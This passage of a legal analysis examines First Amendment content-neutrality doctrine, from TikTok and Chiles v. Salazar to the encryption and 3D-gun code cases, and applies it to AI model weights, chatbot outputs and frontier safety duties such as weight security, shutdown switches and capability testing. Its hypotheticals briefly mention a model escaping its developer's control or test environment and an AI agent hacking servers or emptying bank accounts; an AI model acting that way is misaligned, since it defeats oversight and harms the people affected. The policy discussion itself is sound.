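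*TikTok* raised a similar issue about singling out a speaker. The Supreme Court has long worried that governments can control what people hear by controlling who may speak. Strict scrutiny applies if a law's preference among speakers reflects a preference among messages, but not if something special about a speaker, unrelated to its message, justifies treating it differently. The Court thought TikTok was special because a foreign adversary could use its control over the company to collect data on American users.

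The justices also noted that TikTok could not have avoided the law by changing what it showed. Even if it had shown only cooking videos, it would still have needed a new owner. If a speaker can comply with a law by saying something else, the law probably depends on content.

TikTok's one promising argument about the law's text concerned an exemption that seems to depend on topic. The law's general procedure for apps under foreign control exempts companies whose apps are mainly for reviews of products, businesses or travel. The Court didn't decide whether this made the law content-based, because Congress had named TikTok directly in another part of the law, where the exemption didn't apply. A company that challenged the general procedure could raise the argument again.

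### Does the harm come from the audience's reaction?

A law meant to prevent harm can still be content-based. The law in *Boos v. Barry* banned signs within 500 feet of a foreign embassy if they tended to bring that country's government into public contempt. It was content-based because the harm it addressed was the signs' effect on people who read them.

Roberts applied this idea in *McCullen*, writing that the clinic law would not have been neutral if Massachusetts had been concerned about the "direct impact of speech on its audience" or about listeners' reactions. The state could not have relied on the offense or discomfort that counselors caused patients, but it could rely on blocked doors and crowded sidewalks, because a crowd can block a door even when nobody in it is speaking.

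A court can therefore ask whether the same harm would occur if people said something different, or said nothing. In *Ward*, loud music disturbed people in the Sheep Meadow whether it was opera or rock. In *TikTok*, the company could collect a user's contacts regardless of which videos the user watched. But if a city bans a leaflet because it might persuade people not to vote, the harm depends on the leaflet's message.

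The test is less clear when a listener uses information from speech to do harm. The injury comes from the listener's act, but the act depends on what the speaker taught. Roberts's phrase about the impact of speech on its audience is broad enough to include teaching, though his examples were offense and discomfort. The Court had considered speech that teaches a skill four years earlier, in a case about terrorism, and it decided that case mainly on how the law applied to the speakers' words.

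### Laws about conduct that people can break by speaking

Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support or resources" to a foreign terrorist organization. When a challenge to the law reached the Supreme Court, the penalty was up to 15 years in prison, or life if someone died as a result. The ban covers training and expert advice as well as money, weapons and explosives. Several people and groups wanted to help the PKK, which sought an independent Kurdish state in Turkey, and the LTTE, which sought a Tamil state in Sri Lanka. They planned to teach peaceful skills, such as how to use international law to resolve disputes and how to petition the United Nations.

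The government argued that the law regulated conduct and should get intermediate scrutiny under *O'Brien*, the draft card case. It also suggested that the planned speech had no First Amendment protection because it resembled the words that form a criminal conspiracy. The Court declined to consider this suggestion because the government had not developed it, according to the opinion's footnotes, which are reproduced in *U.S. Supreme Court* (Gurulé, 2010).

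In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court rejected intermediate scrutiny because whether the plaintiffs could speak to the two groups depended on what they said. The law barred them from teaching a "specific skill" or giving advice based on specialized knowledge, but let them share general knowledge. As applied to them, the law was content-based and needed more demanding review. The Court later described this review as strict scrutiny in *McCullen* and in *Chiles v. Salazar*, a 2026 case about therapy.

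The government still won 6–3, with Justices Breyer, Ginsburg and Sotomayor dissenting, according to SCOTUSblog's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. The majority thought that helping a terrorist group with lawful activities also makes it easier for the group to attract money and goods for violence.

A government would have trouble using *City of Austin* to weaken this precedent. It could argue that the line between specialized and general knowledge is as neutral as one between nearby and distant diners, since a person can have specialized knowledge of any topic. But in 2025 the justices cited the terrorism law in *TikTok* as an example of a law that regulates speech by its function or purpose. The two lines also differ, because an official who applies Austin's rule needs only a location, while a prosecutor who applies the terrorism law has to look at what the speaker taught.

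*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) concerned a Vermont law that regulated information as if it were an ordinary product. The law restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records showing what individual doctors prescribed, mainly to stop drug companies from using them to market drugs to those doctors. The Supreme Court struck it down because it singled out marketing and the companies that did it, while letting others use the same records for other purposes.

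The Court also gave an example of an incidental burden on speech in *Sorrell*. A city's ban on outdoor fires can stop a protester from expressing an opinion by burning a flag, but the ban applies equally to someone burning leaves. Vermont's law was different because its restrictions depended on what the companies would use the records to say.

### Chiles v. Salazar and the label "conduct"

The Supreme Court examined the line between speech and conduct most closely in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). The case concerned a 2019 Colorado law that bans licensed counselors from practicing "conversion therapy" on minors. The law defines conversion therapy as any practice or treatment that attempts to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. It expressly allows counselors to offer acceptance and support and to help someone undergoing gender transition. Counselors who break the law can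 be fined, put on probation or lose their license.

Kaley Chiles is a licensed counselor who treats clients only by talking with them. She did not object to Colorado banning physical methods such as electric shocks, but argued that the state could not apply the law to her conversations. The trial court and the Tenth Circuit ruled against her. They applied rational-basis review because they thought the law regulated professional conduct and burdened speech only incidentally.

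On March 31, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one. Justice Gorsuch held that the law, as applied to Chiles's talk therapy, regulates speech based on viewpoint, because it allowed her to help a client accept being gay but not to help a client who wanted to change. He also held that the lower courts had not applied strict enough review. The Court ruled out both rational-basis review and intermediate scrutiny for such a restriction and sent the case back.

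Gorsuch gave little weight to Colorado's description of therapy as a "treatment," writing that the First Amendment "is no word game." He also thought it didn't matter that most applications of the law might involve conduct, because a court has to look at what the law does to the person challenging it, and Chiles only spoke.

He used the example of *Cohen v. California* (1971). Paul Cohen went to a courthouse wearing a jacket with an obscene message about the draft, and California convicted him of disturbing the peace. People usually disturb the peace by doing something, such as starting a fight, but Cohen's only conduct was displaying the words.

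According to Gorsuch's opinion, a burden on speech is incidental to a rule about conduct in two situations:

- The law restricts speech only because it is closely tied to conduct that is separately illegal. An offer to sell contraband is an example.
- The law restricts conduct that carries a message, but only for reasons unrelated to the message. The ban on outdoor fires is an example.

Colorado's law fit neither description. Chiles's clients could lawfully take the steps she wanted to discuss, and Colorado conceded that an unlicensed life coach could lawfully give the same advice. The law also applied to Chiles because of what she said.

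Colorado compared its law to rules that require doctors to tell patients the risks of a procedure. Gorsuch replied that those rules are tied to a separate physical act, which would be an assault without the patient's consent. They also usually require only factual and uncontroversial information. He left room for other laws that require businesses to disclose such information in commercial speech. Courts generally review those laws less strictly.

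Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, agreed that Colorado had restricted speech, but she thought the Court should ask what the state was trying to do. In her view, Colorado was regulating a medical treatment that happens to consist of talking. Chiles could still promote conversion therapy and criticize the ban, including in discussions with patients and their families, but she could not provide the therapy to minors. Jackson pointed to the medical consensus that conversion therapy is ineffective and harmful, and argued that states have long regulated the quality of care.

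Jackson's approach would let a state apply the same standard to a harmful pill and a harmful conversation. But it would make the government's main objective decisive, and almost any restriction on speech can be part of a larger plan to regulate conduct. Gorsuch noted that teaching and protesting are activities too. He added that the American Psychiatric Association once classified homosexuality as a mental disorder, so under Jackson's approach a state could probably have stopped counselors from affirming gay clients at that time. That is a strong reply to a test based on professional consensus, though it doesn't show how states should deal with plainly dangerous advice.

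Colorado's law took one side in a debate. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, agreed with the majority but noted that it had not decided how courts should review a law that regulated what counselors discuss without taking sides. Such a law would still be content-based, but she thought it might not need strict scrutiny if there was no realistic possibility that the government was suppressing ideas. In 2024, for example, the Court declined to apply strict scrutiny to a trademark rule that was content-based but neutral between viewpoints.

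The majority said that content-based laws trigger strict scrutiny "as a general rule," which leaves some room for Kagan's view. But only one other justice joined her opinion in *Chiles*, so a government can't safely assume that a content-based law will face an easier test just because it is neutral between viewpoints.

### Laws with more than one purpose

Legislators often have several reasons for a law, and only some of them may be content-neutral. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court held that the government's concern about data collection was content-neutral. TikTok argued that the government's other concern, secret manipulation of the recommendation algorithm, was about content, and that the whole law should therefore be treated as content-based.

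TikTok could not point to any case in which the Court had chosen a level of review for a federal law with both content-neutral and content-based purposes. It proposed asking whether Congress would have passed the law without its concern about the algorithm. TikTok thought Congress would not have, so strict scrutiny should apply.

The justices declined to decide whether TikTok's proposed test was the right one or whether the concern about the algorithm was content-based. They held only that TikTok would lose under that test, because the evidence adequately showed that Congress would have passed the law just to protect data. A House committee report had focused overwhelmingly on data, and no legislator seemed to have disputed the risk to it. The bill had passed the House by 352 votes to 65 and the Senate by 79 to 18, which made the justices especially reluctant to pick apart Congress's motives.

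TikTok's best evidence was a provision in the law that barred its American operations from cooperating with ByteDance on the recommendation algorithm, even after a sale. TikTok argued that Congress would have had no reason to include this rule if it had cared only about data. The government answered that ByteDance used American data to train the algorithm in China and had refused to stop. The Court accepted this explanation, so a provision that seemed to be about content also had a neutral purpose.

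The choice of test could matter a lot in a closer case. Suppose a city bans drones over demonstrations because they might fall on people and because their footage embarrasses the police. Under the test the Court used in *TikTok*, the ban is neutral if the city would have adopted it for safety alone. A stricter court could apply strict scrutiny whenever preventing embarrassment was a substantial reason for the ban. A more lenient court could ignore that reason as long as the safety reason was real and sufficient. The Court in *TikTok* didn't choose between these approaches.

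Gorsuch doubted that the law was content-neutral. He was glad that the Court had not endorsed the government's interest in preventing covert manipulation of content. Journalists and publishers also decide what to show people without explaining how, he wrote, and what one person calls covert manipulation another calls "editorial discretion." Americans, he added, don't lose their right to make such choices by making them with a foreign adversary. He also worried that arguments about levels of scrutiny can obscure the real constitutional question.

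Gorsuch called his observations tentative, but his concern about editorial discretion is a good reason for a government to keep its purposes separate. If legislators say they want both to prevent theft and to improve what people hear, a challenger will quote the second purpose, and the government will need solid evidence that the first was enough on its own.

### What pushes a law to each side

Courts give some of these features more weight than others. If a law's text draws lines by topic or viewpoint, courts usually treat the law as content-based, and evidence of a neutral purpose can't change that. If the text is neutral, courts give the most weight to the source of the harm and the evidence of purpose.

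| Toward content-neutral | Toward content-based |
|---|---|
| The rule depends on time, place, volume, ownership or a physical act | The rule depends on topic, viewpoint or the skill a speaker teaches |
| Officials read or listen only to apply a line unrelated to the message | Officials have to judge what the speech argues or explains |
| The harm would occur whatever people said | The harm comes from how the audience reacts to the message |
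| Speakers can't avoid the law by changing what they say | Speakers can comply by saying something else |
| The law treats a speaker differently because of a trait unrelated to the message | The law favors some speakers because of what they are likely to say |
| The burden on speech is a side effect of a rule about separate conduct | The person challenging the law only speaks |
| The evidence shows that legislators would have acted for the neutral reason alone | The neutral reason appears to cover a wish to suppress a message |

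## How the test has been applied to software

Computer code is hard to classify because people can read it and computers can run it. A law about a program may restrict what one programmer tells another, what a machine does, or both. Appeals courts first dealt with this problem around 2000, in cases about encryption. Those cases are the closest precedents for AI models.

### The program that unlocked DVDs

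Film studios encrypted their DVDs so that only licensed players could show them. A program called DeCSS removed the encryption, letting anyone copy a film and send it over the internet. Eric Corley posted DeCSS on the website of his magazine for hackers. The studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans distributing tools for getting around such protections. Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered Corley not to post the program or knowingly link to sites that offered it, and the Second Circuit upheld the order in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001).

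The appeals court first held that code can be speech. It reasoned that a novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel, and that a recipe is speech even though it calls for an oven. It added that programmers explain ideas to one another in code, much as musicians use scores.

Corley argued that DeCSS should have the same protection as a recipe or a blueprint. The court disagreed because a recipe produces nothing until a cook has understood it and done the work, whereas a computer can run a program after a single click by someone who understands none of it. The court distinguished the expressive side of DeCSS, which is what a programmer can learn by reading it, from its functional side, which is its capacity to make a computer unlock a DVD.

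Kaplan accepted the objection that code does nothing until someone decides to run it, and that "functionality" was a stand-in for the harm people might do with a program. But he thought that publishing DeCSS led to harm unusually directly, because people were bound to use the program once it was online and everyone who received it could pass on perfect copies. A copyright owner could once have traced pirated books to a printing press and stopped them there, but DeCSS had no such source to shut off. The Second Circuit quoted this reasoning at length and adopted it. The argument depends on how a program spreads and what people do with it, so it would be weaker for a program that few people could misuse.

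### A skeleton key with a slogan on it

Corley also argued that the law was content-based because it singled out the topic of defeating DVD encryption. The court answered that the law applied to DeCSS only because the program could make a computer unlock a DVD, regardless of what it might teach a reader. It compared the law to a ban on skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would be content-neutral even if some of the keys had slogans on them. The court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny.

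Part of that reasoning is out of date. The court relied on the statement in *Ward* that the government's purpose is the "controlling consideration," but since *Reed*, a law whose text draws lines by topic is content-based even if its purpose is neutral. The ban would probably still count as content-neutral, because its text describes what a tool does. Applied to an essay in English on how to defeat the encryption, it would probably be content-based, because the essay teaches a skill and the Supreme Court treated a ban on teaching a "specific skill" as content-based in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*.

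The distinction between programs and essays was already becoming less clear in 2001, when the Second Circuit mentioned in a footnote early programs that could turn English descriptions into source code. The court predicted that computers would increasingly be able to carry out instructions written for people, and AI models now do this routinely. If a computer can act on almost any clear description, courts can't rely much on the fact that a text is executable, and Kaplan's question about how directly publication leads to harm becomes more important.

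### Milder ways to stop piracy

The court agreed that the government could have taken the milder option of punishing people who gained unauthorized access to films and leaving the program alone. Under *Ward*, the ban was still valid despite this option. Corley had not suggested any way to stop the instant worldwide distribution of a working program while restricting its expressive side less.

Some outside briefs proposed another alternative, modeled on Congress's rule for digital audio tape, which required recorders to allow a single copy but block copies of copies. The court found no evidence that a similar technology could stop people from copying DVDs over the internet. It wrote that even if the government has the burden of proof on tailoring, a challenger must first produce enough evidence to put the availability of a less intrusive technology in dispute.

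*McCullen* makes this part of the decision less secure. Massachusetts lost that case partly because it could not cite recent prosecutions under its existing laws, and a court today might ask whether anyone had tried suing the people who copied films. Kaplan's findings would give the government a decent answer, because suing individual copiers does little once perfect copies are widespread. The court's demand for evidence could also survive as a rule that the challenger must make a plausible case for an alternative technology before the government has to respond.

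Kaplan thought the ban on links was a harder question. A site that offered DeCSS might also contain other speech, and people might stop linking to sites for fear that DeCSS was on them. He therefore required clear and convincing evidence that the person who made the link knew DeCSS was on the linked site, knew that offering it was unlawful, and made the link in order to spread it. The Second Circuit upheld the ban on links without deciding whether the First Amendment required a test that strict.

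### Encryption exports

Two professors challenged federal export rules that kept them from freely publishing encryption programs. Judge Krause (2026) compared their cases with *Corley* in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a ruling about files for 3D-printed guns.

In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a professor needed a government license before he could publish the code for an encryption method he had developed. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him. The majority found that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to state ideas precisely and check one another's work. It took no position on object code, the machine-language version, because it had no evidence that people used it expressively. Judge Nelson dissented, calling encryption source code a "building tool" whose ultimate purpose is to encrypt messages.

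*Bernstein* has limited value as precedent. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place. The panel also treated the license as a prior restraint, so it did not decide whether the rules would have passed ordinary intermediate scrutiny.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor wanted to post encryption programs he had written to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In its view, a program's function mattered only later, when a court decides how far the government may regulate. The court chose intermediate scrutiny and sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption export rules satisfied it.

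*Corley* is therefore the only one of the three decisions in which an appeals court worked through the tailoring test.

### Files for 3D-printed guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let people with a 3D printer make a plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute certain digital instructions to people in the state who are not registered or licensed gun manufacturers. The ban covers digital models that may be used to program a printer to make a gun or its parts. The company and a gun rights group sued and argued that all computer code is protected speech.

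The Third Circuit ruled against them on February 12, 2026. Krause agreed with the earlier courts that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that it does not cover "purely functional code" that has no expressive purpose, use or intent. A challenger has to show that the law burdens a use of the code that communicates ideas. Whether it does depends on several facts:

- what kind of code it is;
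- how people use it;
- who is communicating with whom, for example one programmer with another or a person with a machine;
- what the code is for;
- what it communicates, if anything.

The company's complaint listed many types of files but did not explain which ones could program a printer or what ideas they expressed. The company declined the trial judge's invitation to add these details, so the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal without deciding which level of scrutiny applied.

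Krause criticized *Junger* for comparing code with musical scores. Playing music is always expressive, she wrote, but code can also perform tasks that express nothing. She borrowed an example from law professor Orin Kerr, who had pointed out that robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach someone how to do it, though nobody thinks the robbery is speech. Kerr had made the same point about handing someone a padlock, and the Second Circuit had replied in *Corley* that a padlock isn't written in a notation that people can read. That reply explains why code *can* be speech, but it doesn't show that a company communicates through its code when it sends a program to customers who will never read it. Krause's focus on actual use deals with that case better.

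The two approaches could lead to very different results for a state. *Corley* requires the government to justify a ban on a dangerous program under intermediate scrutiny if programmers can learn something from reading the code. Under Krause's approach, a challenger who can't show an expressive use gets no First Amendment review, and the state doesn't have to discuss milder measures.

Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling still increased technology companies' chances of getting First Amendment protection for code, because the Third Circuit had not previously recognized that code could be speech.

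Defense Distributed (2026) has petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more," arguing that the appeals courts are now split. The Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response in September. The state filed its brief on November 25, and the petition was still pending in early December.

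### Model weights

An automated training process sets the billions of numbers in a large model's weights. Nobody writes them as a programmer writes code, and nobody can tell what the model will do by reading them. In *Corley*, by contrast, undisputed evidence showed that experienced programmers could read even object code. Researchers do learn from weights, but mostly by running experiments on them, as an engineer might learn from taking an engine apart.

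Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that the encryption cases don't extend to weights. His best argument is that those cases protected source code because people use it to express ideas to one another, and people don't use weights that way. If he is right, most limits on distributing weights would get rational-basis review. The word "general" in his title leaves room for exceptions, such as when a scientist publishes weights so that others can check a result. A limit that burdened that kind of release could get intermediate scrutiny.

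Krause's list of facts mostly supports Rozenshtein, since people use weights mainly to make a computer do something. But a developer could borrow Defense Distributed's argument in the gun case that its files were "mere information stores" that did nothing by themselves. Krause did not decide how such files should be classified. Weights also need a separate program to load them. Kaplan's answer to Corley would probably apply here too. He said that the need for another program matters little if people are certain to run a file once they have it.

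A developer's better argument is that people need the weights to get a model's answers. A printing press isn't speech, but a ban on presses would burden newspapers. If the First Amendment protects the answers, a ban on distributing the weights could burden speech even if the weights express nothing. A court would have to decide whether the burden was large enough to trigger First Amendment scrutiny, a question the Supreme Court left open in *TikTok*. If it was, the court would apply intermediate scrutiny to a ban based on a danger unrelated to the model's message, and strict scrutiny to a ban adopted because officials disliked the model's political answers.

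*Corley* would help a state more in showing that such a ban is content-neutral than in showing that it is narrowly tailored. Like DeCSS, weights cannot be recalled once copies have spread. But DeCSS had essentially one function, while a general-purpose model can translate letters, write software and answer questions about history. A complete ban on distributing such a model would affect far more harmless activity, so the state would find it harder to show that the ban did not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

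### Are a chatbot's answers speech?

The best-known ruling on a model's outputs is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from a federal trial court in Florida. A 14-year-old boy killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother sued the chatbot's developer and Google, among others. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims because users have a right to receive the chatbot's speech.

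Judge Anne Conway allowed the developer to rely on its users' rights, comparing it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to defend the rights of young male customers. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared the chatbot to video game characters and to people on social media, both of which have received First Amendment protection. Conway thought they had not explained how the chatbot was similar to either, or why words that a language model strings together are speech.

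The ruling was preliminary and does not bind other courts. According to *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, the case later settled, so the court never reached a final decision.

Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), as AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) pointed out in criticizing Conway's decision. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court recognized that platforms express themselves when they curate their feeds. In a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted, Barrett considered a platform where people decide to remove posts promoting a certain candidate and build an algorithm to find them. She wrote that the First Amendment protects this choice even if the algorithm does most of the deleting. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like, or about owners who "hand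 the reins to an AI tool" and tell it to remove hateful posts, because in such cases a person may not have made the expressive choice.

Barrett raised these as questions and did not answer them, and she was writing about platforms that sort other people's posts, not chatbots. But she may not be alone. EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* reads *Moody* as showing that Justices Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch also tied protection to human choices.

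In August 2026, a California judge refused to block a state law on addictive feeds for minors. He reasoned that a personalized feed is a "mirror" of the user's interests and not free speech, according to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026). A chatbot is harder to describe as a mirror because its developer trains it to answer in some ways and not others, though nobody chooses each sentence.

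Other lawsuits have not settled whether AI outputs are speech. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google failed to end a suit over false statements its AI had made about the activist Robby Starbuck. That ruling alone is weak evidence either way, because people can also be sued for defamation over their own words. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a case that raises the question more directly. A woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, and argues that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI.

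### Whose speech would it be?

The law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson defended constitutional protection for AI outputs in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). A model has no constitutional rights, but they argued that its developers and users do. Developers shape a model's outputs, and users read them and use the model for their own writing.

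Barthold thinks the users' right to receive information is the stronger basis. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made people return a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold argues that the effect on the reader matters, not where the text came from. He adds that a state can't avoid the problem by regulating only the developer. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court refused to let a city hold a bookseller responsible for the contents of every book in his shop, because he would have stocked fewer books, leaving the public with less to read.

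Barthold compares a developer's work in choosing training data, setting a model's objectives and designing its guardrails to that of a newspaper editor. EFF, a digital rights group, made a similar argument in *Garcia* about the choices of both creators and users. It also warned that if outputs had no protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticize the administration. That is probably the best practical argument for protection, because rational-basis review would be a weak safeguard against such a law.

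If this view is right, a rule about what a model may tell people on a given topic would usually face strict scrutiny, and a content-neutral rule would face intermediate scrutiny. Barthold expects most current proposals, such as bans on AI companions for minors, to fail strict scrutiny.

Peter Salib, a law professor, took the opposite position in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argued that protected speech requires a speaker with rights who is communicating something. Developers build models that can produce almost any statement, including many the developers have never thought of and would reject. A user who asks a question isn't the author of the answer either. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, made a similar argument in *Garcia*, saying that models generate text statistically and without human intent. It added that copyright law denies protection to material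 that no human created.

On Salib's view, many rules about AI outputs would get only rational-basis review. He left room for weaker protection, possibly intermediate scrutiny, when a rule interferes with people's ability to read or to speak for themselves.

Salib's argument works better against developers than against users. It is hard to call an answer the developer's message if nobody at the company anticipated it or agrees with it. But a reader can learn from a text no matter who or what wrote it, and even Conway let the company invoke its users' rights. The listener cases are imperfect precedents, because the pamphlets and books in them had human authors. The Supreme Court has not decided whether that matters.

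*Corley* suggests that the answer may also depend on who or what receives the output. The Second Circuit wrote that a programmer's communication to a computer is never protected, but communication to a program's user may be. It discussed an earlier case about software that issued signals to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers had told customers to follow the signals with "no second-guessing," and the court had held that the software, as marketed, did not produce protected speech. It acknowledged that the same signals might have been speech to a customer who treated them as advice.

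An AI agent that breaks into a server sends commands to a machine, so a state could regulate those commands with little First Amendment difficulty. If the same model explains to a person how to make a virus more contagious, the harm depends on what the person learns, and a rule against that explanation would look much more like a content-based restriction on speech.

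## Which frontier AI safety duties count as content-neutral

Whether a court would classify an AI safety duty as content-neutral depends largely on whether the harm it addresses comes from what people read or hear. Instructions for making a nerve agent do harm only because somebody learns from them, which isn't true of a thief copying model weights or an AI agent emptying a bank account. Most of the safety duties that legislators have considered deal mainly with one of these two kinds of harm.

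The table lists the level of review courts would most likely apply to each duty, assuming they give models and their answers some First Amendment protection. Courts have not yet ruled on any of these duties, so these are predictions.

| Duty | How the harm occurs | Likely level of review |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model weights against theft | Someone copies the model without permission | Rational-basis review, or intermediate scrutiny at most |
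| Keep a way to shut the model down | The model acts and nobody can stop it | Rational-basis review, or intermediate scrutiny at most |
| Test for dangerous actions, such as hacking | The model acts | Rational-basis review or intermediate scrutiny |
| Test for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a virus | Someone learns from the model | Probably intermediate scrutiny |
| Withhold a model because of what it does | The model acts | Intermediate scrutiny |
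| Withhold a model because of what it explains | Someone learns from the model | Probably strict scrutiny |
| Stop a model from giving weapons instructions | Someone learns from the model | Strict scrutiny |

### Guarding the weights and keeping an off switch

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to protect their models' weights from theft. A state could compare this duty to a rule that laboratories must lock up dangerous pathogens. The duty applies regardless of what the model outputs, and a developer can't comply by changing the model's answers. If the duty covers only access that the developer hasn't authorized, the developer can still publish the weights, and the only burden on speech is the cost of security.

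A developer could reply that legislators worry about stolen weights partly because of what a thief could learn from them. If the state's findings mentioned only terrorists asking a stolen model about viruses, the reason for the duty to secure weights would depend on what the model communicates. But thieves could also use a stolen model to break into computers, and the developer isn't trying to communicate with thieves. The reply is much stronger if the state defines security so broadly that a developer may not release its weights at all. Such a rule would stop developers from sharing weights with users who want them, and courts could apply intermediate scrutiny even if its purpose were neutral.

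A duty to keep a shutdown mechanism is even further from speech. Requiring an emergency switch on a newspaper's presses doesn't make the newspaper any less free. In its suit over Colorado's AI law, xAI argued that developing a model is an "expressive act," according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026). On that view, almost any rule about a model's design could burden speech, but a shutdown mechanism doesn't change any of the model's answers until someone uses it.

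An order to use the mechanism, however, would cut off everyone who relies on the model, much as closing TikTok would have cut off its users. A court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny if officials could give the order only when a model had escaped its developer's control. It would apply strict scrutiny to any additional power to give the order because the model was spreading false claims about an election.

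### Testing for actions and testing for knowledge

Suppose a state requires developers to run two tests on every model above a computing threshold. In one, the model tries to break into other machines on a sealed computer network. In the other, evaluators ask it how to make a known virus more contagious, and experts grade the answers.

The hacking test is easy to classify as content-neutral because the evaluators record what the model does to other machines, and under *Corley* even a programmer's communication with a computer has no First Amendment protection.

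The virus test is harder to defend as content-neutral. A developer could argue that the law names a topic and requires graders to judge how well the model explains it. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court treated a ban on teaching a "specific skill" as content-based. *City of Austin* wouldn't help the state much, because the graders would be judging the substance of the answers rather than checking something like a sign's location.

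The state could answer that a test by itself doesn't stop anyone from speaking. The graders measure a capability, much as engineers measure how a car crumples in a crash, and the developer can release the model whatever the score. The state may want the results for purposes that don't require suppressing the model's answers, such as preparing hospitals for an attack or deciding which laboratories need better security.

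I think the state's answer is good as long as the duty to test doesn't depend on the topic of speech. Justice Kagan noted in *Paxton* that a $20 charge for speaking about the Supreme Court would get strict scrutiny, even though it wouldn't ban any speech.

 

A testing duty that applied only to models that discuss biology would resemble that charge, because a developer could avoid the expense by avoiding the topic. If the duty instead covers every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a developer must pay for the virus test even if its model refuses to discuss viruses. The burden then doesn't depend on what the model outputs, so intermediate scrutiny is more likely.

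The argument gets weaker as the consequences of the score grow. If the result goes into a confidential file, the test is close to an ordinary inspection. If the developer has to publish the result, the law compels speech, which courts review under separate rules. And if a bad score blocks the model's release, the test becomes part of a restriction on the topic it measures. Calling the requirement a "safety test" wouldn't help the state much, since Justice Gorsuch refused in *Chiles* to let Colorado's label for talk therapy decide the level of review.

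A state could also measure the danger without grading answers. Evaluators could give volunteers a harmless laboratory task and compare those who use the model with those who don't. This might be a better test, but it probably wouldn't change the classification, because the volunteers who do better would still be learning from the model's answers.

### Withholding a model that fails

If releasing a model counts as speech, a ban on release like the one in SB 1047 is a heavy burden, because nobody outside the company could use the model for anything.

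The level of review would depend on why the model failed. In the TikTok case, the justices noted that the company could not have avoided the law by changing what it showed. A developer whose model keeps breaking out of its test environment is in a similar position, because the model would still fail even if the developer removed every fact about chemistry from it. But if a model fails because it explains nerve agents too well, the developer can comply by training it to decline those questions. That changes the content of the model's output, which suggests that the rule is content-based.

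The state would have only a weak argument that withholding the whole model, including its recipes and translations, doesn't target one topic, because that topic would still trigger the ban. The ban would also burden more harmless speech, making it harder to defend at any level of scrutiny.

The definition of catastrophic risk in the three state laws combines both kinds of danger. If a future law used that definition to block releases, it would have both content-neutral and content-based purposes. Under the test TikTok proposed, the state would have to show that legislators would have passed the ban even if cyberattacks and loss of control had been their only concerns. Legislators could make this easier to show by putting each danger in its own section and providing that the rest of the law survives if a court strikes one section down.

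### Limits on what a model may say

A rule against giving weapons instructions is the clearest content-based duty on the list, because whether a developer breaks it depends on the content of the model's output, and the harm comes from what a reader learns.

The state's best argument is that such a rule doesn't favor any viewpoint, so it might qualify for the milder review that Justice Kagan suggested in *Chiles*, in an opinion that only one other justice joined. A narrow rule about nerve agents would be a good candidate.

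A state could also argue that the First Amendment doesn't protect help with a crime. Federal law already forbids teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a violent crime or knows that the student intends to use it for one. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help criminals.

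Both examples depend on what the speaker knew or intended. An AI developer usually doesn't know who is asking a question or why, so a rule that punished the developer for every dangerous answer would go well beyond those examples. It would also resemble the bookseller ordinance that the Supreme Court struck down in *Smith v. California*. A rule would be easier to defend if it applied only when a developer knew its model was giving such answers and did nothing, though it would probably still be content-based.

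### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

A lawsuit over fake nude images is the closest thing so far to a test of these arguments. Minnesota's law, which took effect on August 1, 2026, applies to companies whose tools let users "nudify" photographs, which means creating a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate part not visible in the original. The state can seek up to $500,000 per violation. xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool edits and generates images, sued over the law in July.

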